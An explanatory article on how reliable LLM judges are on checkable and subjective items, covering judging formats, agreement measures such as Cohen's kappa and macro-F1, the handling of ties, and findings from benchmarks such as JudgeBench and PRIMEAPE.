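# How reliable LLM judges are on checkable and subjective items, and what they do when two answers are equally good

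## What is an LLM judge, and what counts as a correct verdict?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses answers from other language models. Researchers and companies use judges because human experts are too slow and costly to grade open-ended answers at scale, and the older automatic measures work badly. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and they do poorly on tasks like story writing, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The name "LLM judge" and the usual prompts come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, on which GPT-4 and other judges graded the answers of six models.

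*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in seven languages that compares judges with human annotators. In one item, the judge compares two answers to the question of what Chris Tucker's first film was. Answer A names *House Party 3* (1994) and adds that Tucker's breakthrough came a year later with *Friday*. Answer B names *Friday*, then withdraws it and names *Panther* (1995). The annotator cited Wikipedia for *House Party 3* and marked A as more truthful and better overall. The annotator marked a tie on relevance, naturalness and safety because both answers address the question, sound human and contain nothing harmful.

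A judge receives the same material as text, followed by an instruction to write A, B or Tie beside each of the five criteria. Gu and colleagues put the general case into a short formula:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to assess, C is the context around it (mainly the prompt), and ⊕ joins the two into one text. P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over what comes next, and E is the evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. A judge is therefore an ordinary text generator. Because a small change to C can change the verdict on the same x, any measure of reliability applies to a model together with its prompt.

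### Judging formats

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it gives a single answer a score (1 to 10 in MT-Bench) or a verdict such as correct or incorrect.

Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between pairwise and pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so five models yield ten pairs per question and twenty yield 190. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but its scores may be too coarse to separate two answers of similar quality, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

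Either format can include a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct and which the judge compares with the answer it is grading. A benchmark with an answer key supplies a reference that somebody has already verified. For their maths questions, Zheng and colleagues instead had the judge model solve the problem in a separate call and pasted its solution into the prompt, so any mistake in that solution carried over into the grading.

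The designer also decides which verdicts are available. Gu and colleagues describe pairwise prompts with two, three and four options. With two, the judge has to pick a winner, even if the two answers are identical. With three, it can also declare a tie, and with four, it can specify whether the tied answers are "both good" or "both bad".

Judges are used mainly in benchmarks and in training. On a benchmark, a judge grades the answers of many models, and the operator combines the verdicts into scores or a ranking. In training, the verdicts serve as rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then adapt another model to produce answers that score highly. Gu and colleagues count reward models as judges.

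### Two standards for a correct verdict

Researchers use two standards to decide whether a verdict is correct, and the two do not always give the same result.

One standard for a correct verdict is an independently checked answer. Remeli and Hardt (2026) used this standard in *Correct Looks Better*. They turned five benchmarks with known answers into free-form questions, which let them compare a ranking from pairwise verdicts with a ranking by accuracy.

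The other standard is human preference. No answer key exists for a poem, or for advice on comforting a friend whose dog has died (an item in *PRIMEAPE*), so people have to compare the answers. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Researchers usually collect several ratings per item, merge them into one "gold label", and count how often the judge matches it.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that many items have no single correct label. Two careful raters may disagree about whether an answer is helpful because they want different lengths, or about whether a remark is toxic because they come from different cultures. A yes-or-no form adds to the problem because a rater who finds both options reasonable still has to tick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters tick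 every option they find reasonable, and they tested this on toxicity ratings with five commercial models as judges. By their measure, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method.

The two standards can easily lead to different verdicts. Suppose two answers both reach the right sum, but only one explains the steps. Checking the sums gives a tie, but most readers would probably prefer the answer with the explanation. A judge that picks that answer is therefore correct if the standard is reader preference, but incorrect if the standard is the checked sum.

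Questions lie on a scale from objective, where the standard is a checked answer, to subjective, where it is human preference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a scale, with GPT-4.1 rating 3,000 user questions for subjectivity from 0 to 5. Many questions call for both standards. An essay on the causes of the First World War is a matter of judgement, but its dates are right or wrong. Similarly, a reader may find one of two valid proofs clearer. For one MT-Bench question, the models had to write headlines on bio-energy that were "catchy, yet scientifically accurate".

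In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 72.4% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness, but only 13.8% a tie on overall quality. So in at least 58% of the pairs, they preferred one answer overall even though they considered both equally truthful. In about one in ten pairs, they preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another.

### Four cases that people call a tie

A pair is a quality tie when its two answers are equally good by the standard in use. The word "tie" can also mean other things, so it is important to distinguish four cases.

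Two identical answers are tied by any standard, and two answers that differ only in presentation are nearly tied. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats the latter as "content-equivalent" pairs. For example, one answer might have citation markers or source titles that add nothing to its substance.

Two answers tie on correctness when both are right or both are wrong. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One model answered $115 and another $295. Both are wrong, although someone might prefer $295 because it is closer. Two right answers can also differ in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* includes pairs with the same correct final answer in which one answer gives fuller or more specific support. In *Correct Looks Better*, most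 judgments were of pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect.

**Answers that people rate as equal** have different texts, but most annotators prefer neither. Zhang and colleagues call these cases high-agreement ties. Whether a pair is a tie depends on the annotators as well as the answers. When judging naturalness, the annotators in *PRIMEAPE* declared a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. Differences between the answers may explain some of that gap, since the models wrote them separately in each language, but the annotators probably also understood "natural" differently.

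When people disagree about which of two answers is better, no single verdict is correct for everyone. One question in the data of Zhang and colleagues is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. If two annotators choose the long answer and two choose the short one, the average is a tie that no annotator chose. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators picked different winners, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. They found them in about 39% of MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and 24% of HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each). Verbosity, complexity, ambiguous prompts and similar factors influenced over 75% of the disagreements, so most were not annotator mistakes.

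### Accuracy, agreement and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the checked answer. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters, such as a judge and a person, give the same verdict. Because raw agreement is measured without an answer key, it cannot show which rater is right.

Both figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who pick at random between A and B will agree half the time, or a third of the time if they can also pick a tie. The well-known claim by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time leaves out ties, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%.

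Cohen's kappa builds the correction into the number:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 pairs and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, so their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

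We compute p_e by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. It can be very high when one label dominates. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators marked 94.6% of the pairs as a tie on safety. A program that always answered "Tie" would have a raw agreement of 94.6% with them, but p_e would also be 94.6%, so its kappa would be 0.

Kappa between human annotators roughly indicates how objective or subjective a task is. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 comparisons with four labels, two of them for ties, and each pair of annotators reached a kappa between 0.67 and 0.77. The paper takes this as evidence that the task is decidable and not a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, but they use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small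 ones, so the comparison is only approximate.

The rate at which people agree with one another is also an awkward benchmark for a judge, because a judge can exceed it just by voting with the majority. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among people is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

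### From verdicts to a ranking

A benchmark with many models has to turn thousands of separate verdicts into one order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It belongs to a tradition of measurement by comparison that *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces to Thurstone's work in 1927. Each model i has a single positive strength θ_i, and the probability that it beats model j is:

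P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons, and two models of equal strength each win half. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale from chess by taking 400 times the base-10 logarithm, so a threefold advantage in strength is about 191 points.

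Unlike a plain count of wins, this method gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It can therefore place models that were never compared directly on the same scale, without comparing every pair. But *RankJudge* (2026), which uses the formula to rate judges against test items, notes that when the data are complete, the resulting order is the same as ranking by the raw number of wins.

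Reward models commonly use the same formula, which Zhang and colleagues write as P(A > B) = logistic(r_A − r_B). Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers, and the logistic function turns their difference into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for a tie. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) scores a tie as 0.5, or half a win for each side, as is common. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous models, used an equivalent method that pulls the two ratings together. Tang and colleagues doubt that this is justified. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes they studied, and were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no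 effect on how likely a tie was. When the researchers stopped updating the ratings after a tie, their predictions of later votes improved by 1–3% in relative terms.

The treatment of ties may have little effect on a ranking. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework*, the order of the models stayed largely the same after a refit without ties. The loss of information is a more serious concern, because the formula records the same even result whether ten people all call a pair equal or split five against five.

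## How accurate are judges when an item has a checkable answer?

A strong judge gives the right verdict on almost every item when the prompt includes a correct reference answer. Without one, it does well mainly on questions it could have answered itself.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both situations using 160 questions that finance professionals wrote, each with a full reference answer. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two, and the task is to show the effect on her accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year, and counts nine months of it in 2023, or $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 by then, so she must also record $4,875 as an expense still to be paid. A judge that could not apply this accounting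 rule might accept an answer that recorded only the $3,000.

The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer wrong if any part was wrong. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the answers to them. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

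Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts in the pairwise test.

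| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
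| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Most of this gap probably came from lacking the correct answer, because the expert reference raised kappa to 0.83 on the questions it had gotten wrong. Those questions might also have been harder to grade for some other reason.

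Agreement was lower in the pointwise test than in the pairwise one, partly because the judge could no longer rely on exactly one of two answers being right. Without a reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. Being able to solve a question therefore helps a judge grade it but does not guarantee good grading.

### Judging with a reference answer

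Researchers call grading an answer by comparing it with a reference answer "answer matching". If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the judge only has to decide whether "the city is Canberra" means the same as "Canberra", so it does not need to know the capital. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference answer could grade accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly.

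The judge prompt in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of factual questions, is typical. It instructs Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the final answer in a response, compare it with the reference answer and write 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A response with the right core answer is still correct if it includes extra information. A response that contradicts or omits the reference answer gets a 0.

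The alternative is a rule-based check, in which a program compares the text or number with the answer key. This takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it can fail a correct answer because of its format. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they collected answers to exam questions for *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too and discarded those on which it disagreed with the program. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that formatting had caused them.

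Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared model judges with a rule-based check. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with correct answers computed from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Some questions ask for a single measurement from one paper, and others for a count, a median or a trend over several years. One model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question in six set-ups with different ways of looking things up, giving 4,530 answers. Each answer had a few sentences followed by the result in a fixed format. A program scored the result using set tolerances, such as 1% for a single measurement and 5% for a median. The judges saw the sentences but not the formatted result, and were given the correct answer and the tolerance.

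Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the program on 99.4% of the answers. It accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the program on 88.4% and 85.0%, even though they were given the correct answer. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 79.6%, because only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.98 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.67 for Qwen3-14B and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B.

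Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested a wider range of recent judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Ten judge models then graded the answers against the verified solutions, each with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 designs in all. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

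The average is partly circular. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, and they settled only the remaining 47 items by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so every verdict on those items counts as correct. The average could not have fallen below about 90%, even if every verdict on the 47 disputed items had been wrong. Han and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their answer key did not depend on the judges.

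In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt were acceptances of a wrong answer. With the longest and most detailed prompt, the share was 52.4%, although accuracy hardly changed. On the 124 items where the designs nearly all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash was grading answers from another Gemini model, which might explain some of its leniency.

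Some of these errors come from uncertainty about what counts as a match. Under the guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is incorrect if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the addition is not false. Other graders use different standards. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers questions about statutes, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that they rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge, which might have been right to reject them under the "December 20" rule.

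### Wrong references and questions with several good answers

A reference helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions that MT-Bench supplied as references were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They rewrote these references before running their own tests.

They also measured the effect of wrong references by editing expert references to make the final answer wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given the expert reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. With a reference from an unrelated question, kappa was 0.50, about the same as with none. A wrong reference mostly led judges to reject correct answers, but in some cases a judge noticed the mistake and graded the answer correctly.

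Overruling the reference helps when the reference is wrong, but it also means the judge is doing more than comparing two texts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct name in a reference with an incorrect one, then pairing the altered reference with answers that gave either name. The verdicts became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge model had learned in training. A correct reference could cause the same conflict if the facts have changed since the model was trained.

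Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can use a model's answers as references after checking them, which usually takes less work than writing new ones. When the references were GPT-4o answers that annotators had confirmed were correct, kappa was 0.61, not far from the 0.69 for expert references.

References can also do harm when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking 310 summaries for errors flagged more of the correct sentences when the prompt included a reference summary. The evidence is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under a strict scoring method (p = 0.047) but not under a more generous one (p = 0.133). The effect is plausible, though, because two accurate summaries of one article can include different facts.

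### Without a reference, on questions the judge can solve

A judge without a reference answer can use its own solution as the reference, as in the maths grading by Zheng and colleagues. In the pairwise test by Krumdick and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. The developer of a new benchmark may not know which questions the judge can answer.

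On average, the judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading their own work than when grading other models' work. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. An expert reference reduced the gap.

JudgeBench tests how well judges can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one without a reference. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Of the 350 resulting pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding.

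Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to have a similar style. Correct answers average 562 tokens (words or parts of words) and incorrect ones 561, so always picking the longer answer would help a judge little or not at all overall. Length could still affect its verdict on individual pairs.

The judge saw each pair in both orders. A verdict counted as correct if the judge picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and declared a tie once. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a chance level of 50%, which is the expected score for a judge that picks an answer at random but keeps the same pick in both orders. A judge that guessed separately each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of the pairs, and a judge that always picked the first answer shown would score 0. A score below 50% can therefore reflect inconsistency as well as poor reasoning.

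GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to solve the question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the second prompt and the best reward model both scored 64.3%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The 80.9% was the top score in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the models of late 2026 are.

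Reasoning effort had an effect in this test, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff found none when the judge had a reference. The two tests used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But extra reasoning should help more when the judge has to solve the problem than when it only has to compare an answer with a reference.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Overall, each model's score as a solver was close to its score as a judge:

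| Model | Solving the questions | Judging the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

These are averages, so they do not show that a model misjudged the same questions it failed to solve. All four models were better at judging than solving in maths, but worse in coding. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths questions and judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly, compared with 73.8% and 59.5% in coding. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot than errors in code.

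Judges may find it particularly hard to spot their own mistakes. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Part of the drop probably came from the new pairs being harder in general, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them than on pairs built from its own answers.

### Without a reference, on questions the judge cannot solve

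The solar cell questions are an extreme case, because nobody can work out the median efficiency of hundreds of devices without the data. When Han and colleagues removed the correct answer from the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with the program fell from 99.4% to 84.9%, and its kappa from 0.98 to 0.56. The small judges did little better than chance, with kappas of 0.09 for Qwen3-14B and 0.11 for Qwen3-8B.

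The strong and weak judges made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also found that judges gave wrong answers too much credit in all three languages tested. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and on a sample with human labels, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to those labels.

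The type of question made a large difference. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Claude Opus 5.5's kappa rose from at most 0.09 without the answer to 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends with it.

Giving the judge background material instead of the answer helps only if the material is enough to check the claim. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, background knowledge raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect items) from 0.645 to 0.852 on 500 pairs, while a reference answer raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because a correct answer in that test repeated the reference. Han and colleagues gave their judges up to eight passages from the research literature, too few to confirm a median that depends on dozens or hundreds of papers, and Claude Opus 5.5's kappa rose only from 0.56 to 0.58.

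One of the six set-ups could query the solar cell database in SQL, a language for searching and calculating with tables. Without the correct answer in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from this set-up, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the set-ups that searched text. When the judge could also read the queries and their results, it caught some mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the correct answer in the prompt, it accepted 0.8%.

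### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

A judge's overall accuracy combines the questions it can solve with those it cannot:

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of items the judge can solve, a is its accuracy on those items, and b is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the judge can solve 60 of them. It grades 57 of those 60 correctly (95%) and 22 of the other 40 (55%, only slightly better than a coin toss), so its overall accuracy is 79%.

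Of the judge's 21 errors, 3 are on items it can solve and 18 are on items it cannot, so about 86% fall on the hardest 40% of the benchmark. Those items often matter most for comparing strong models, since most strong models get the easy ones right. Someone who validated the judge on a sample of easy items would measure 95% accuracy and could easily miss the problem.

The same judge is also less accurate on harder benchmarks. If it could solve only 30 of the 100 items, its overall accuracy would fall to 67%, even with a and b unchanged.

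Errors can also cancel out. With the retrieved passages, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the accuracy of the solar cell answers at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones, so the two kinds of error nearly balanced, and an operator who looked only at the total would have missed them.

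### Does it help to show the judge the reasoning?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge could use that reasoning as evidence. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges with and without showing them this reasoning. The judges had no reference and had to give a verdict without any reasoning of their own, so the results may not apply to judges that reason first.

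On 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted about 50% of the wrong ones if it saw only the answer, and about 86% if it also saw the reasoning. One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The reasoning contained the wrong album for the song and a plausible story about the wrong woman, and weak judges accepted the answer after reading that reasoning.

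Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter. It accepted about 8% of wrong answers, down from about 29%, but rejected about 44% of correct answers, up from about 9%. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. On a set with more correct answers, the same change could have lowered its accuracy.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, seeing the reasoning instead raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it then accepted 99.0% of all answers, and a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%, because Qwen3-8B had solved that share of the problems.

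All the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 than when it came from Qwen3-8B, a weaker model. Tu and colleagues think DeepSeek's reasoning looked convincing even when the answer was wrong.

The researchers tested what the judges were reacting to by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0% when they came at the start. Making the sentences false lowered acceptance further for several judges, but adding more false sentences did not consistently increase the effect.

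The verdicts therefore depended partly on how smoothly the reasoning read. This is a problem when the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is correct, because a model can reach a correct answer through untidy or even faulty reasoning.

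## How far do judges agree with people on subjective items?

Judges agree with people on subjective items more often than chance, but much less often than they agree with an answer key on checkable ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *PRIMEAPE*, in which Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers.

The researchers collected 125 instructions in English, such as a request for a funny poem for Women's Day, and translated 20 of them into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. Annotators rejected 245 pairs under guidelines that excluded, for example, questions that needed specialist knowledge. For each remaining pair, one annotator chose A, B or a tie on each of the five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. A colleague then reviewed the work.

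Each judge assessed all five criteria in one reply. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human labels. Always choosing the most common human label for each criterion and language would have matched 66.0%, more than any of the other eleven judges. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Why accuracy hides the difference

The best judge is hardly more accurate than a program that never reads the answers. So many of people's verdicts on safety and truthfulness are ties that a program can match most of them by always writing "Tie".

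Macro-F1 removes this advantage by scoring each label separately. For one label, such as Tie:

F1 = 2 × matches / (times the judge used the label + times people used it)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for A, B and Tie, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose people label 100 pairs as 70 ties, 20 wins for A and 10 wins for B. A program that always writes "Tie" has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for Tie but 0 for A and B, so its macro-F1 is only 0.27. Suppose a judge instead writes Tie 58 times, A 25 times and B 17 times, and matches people on 50, 12 and 6 of these, respectively. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 68%, but its F1 scores are 0.78 for Tie, 0.53 for A and 0.44 for B, so its macro-F1 is 0.59.

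In *PRIMEAPE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 49.4 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for always choosing the majority label. Nine of the twelve judges scored above that baseline. The table shows macro-F1 by criterion.

| Criterion | Human ties | Best judge | Average of twelve judges | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 44.8 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 33.7 | 26.8 |
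| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 39.3 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 30.3 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 51.0 | 43.3 | 22.9 |

Qwen3-32B was the best judge on overall quality, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other four criteria.

The best judge scored lowest on naturalness, which is largely a matter of taste. Scores on safety were also low, but because many judges named a safer answer where the annotator saw no difference. In Yoruba, three judges matched only 6% of the safety labels because they almost always chose one answer over the other. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

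Small changes to the set-up affected which judge looked best. The researchers tried three wordings of the prompt, and the same judge came first with all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

Asking judges for reasons did not reliably improve their agreement with people. It raised the average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when judges assessed all the criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed the criteria one at a time. The reasons also gave little sign that a verdict differed from the human label. In those cases, people who read only the judge's reason could identify the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time.

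### Does agreement fall as items become more subjective?

If subjectivity makes judging harder, judges should do worse on tasks where people agree less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this with two rating tasks, in addition to their test with exam answers. Grok 4.1 wrote 600 sentences ranging from negative to positive in sentiment and another 600 that varied in toxicity. Ten people rated the sentiment of each sentence in the first set, and 15 rated the toxicity of each sentence in the second, both on a scale of 1 to 7.

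Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement like kappa, but it works for any number of raters and for numerical scales. It was 0.86 among the people who rated sentiment and 0.68 among those who rated toxicity, so toxicity was the more subjective task.

Ten models then rated about 500 sentences of each kind, using three prompts and four scales, which made 120 designs per task. On toxicity, 83% of the designs differed from the combined human rating by an average of more than half a point per sentence, compared with 3% on sentiment.

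Design also mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised alpha between judges and people from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity, but barely changed it on sentiment (0.963 to 0.964). Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suspect that judges treat 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

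These errors are small. The average toxicity rating was off by 0.16 points, while two widely used classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, underestimated it by 1.03 and 0.82 points.

Two tasks are also weak evidence for a general rule, because sentiment and toxicity differ in more than subjectivity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same pattern in their exam answers, where design choices mattered most on ambiguous items. But they defined ambiguous items as those on which the designs disagreed most, so this result is partly circular.

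Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges' bias toward answers from their own model family. The bias was 5.7 points on overall quality and 5.3 on naturalness, but only 1.7 on safety.

### Clinical answers and long documents

Matching expert judgement is also difficult because the judge may lack the expert's knowledge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six clinicians in Rwanda. Both groups scored answers that five language models and local clinicians had given to community health workers' questions about patient care. The scores ran from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including clear communication, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context.

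Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. A judge counted as equivalent to them on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Of the single judges, Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with equivalent scores on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. A weighted average of several judges was equivalent on five.

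A judge that is always too lenient could still rank answers in the right order, so its leniency may be easy to correct. The result for demographic bias is worse. The clinicians found some bias in the answers, but the judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score, and no adjustment can recover a ranking from identical scores.

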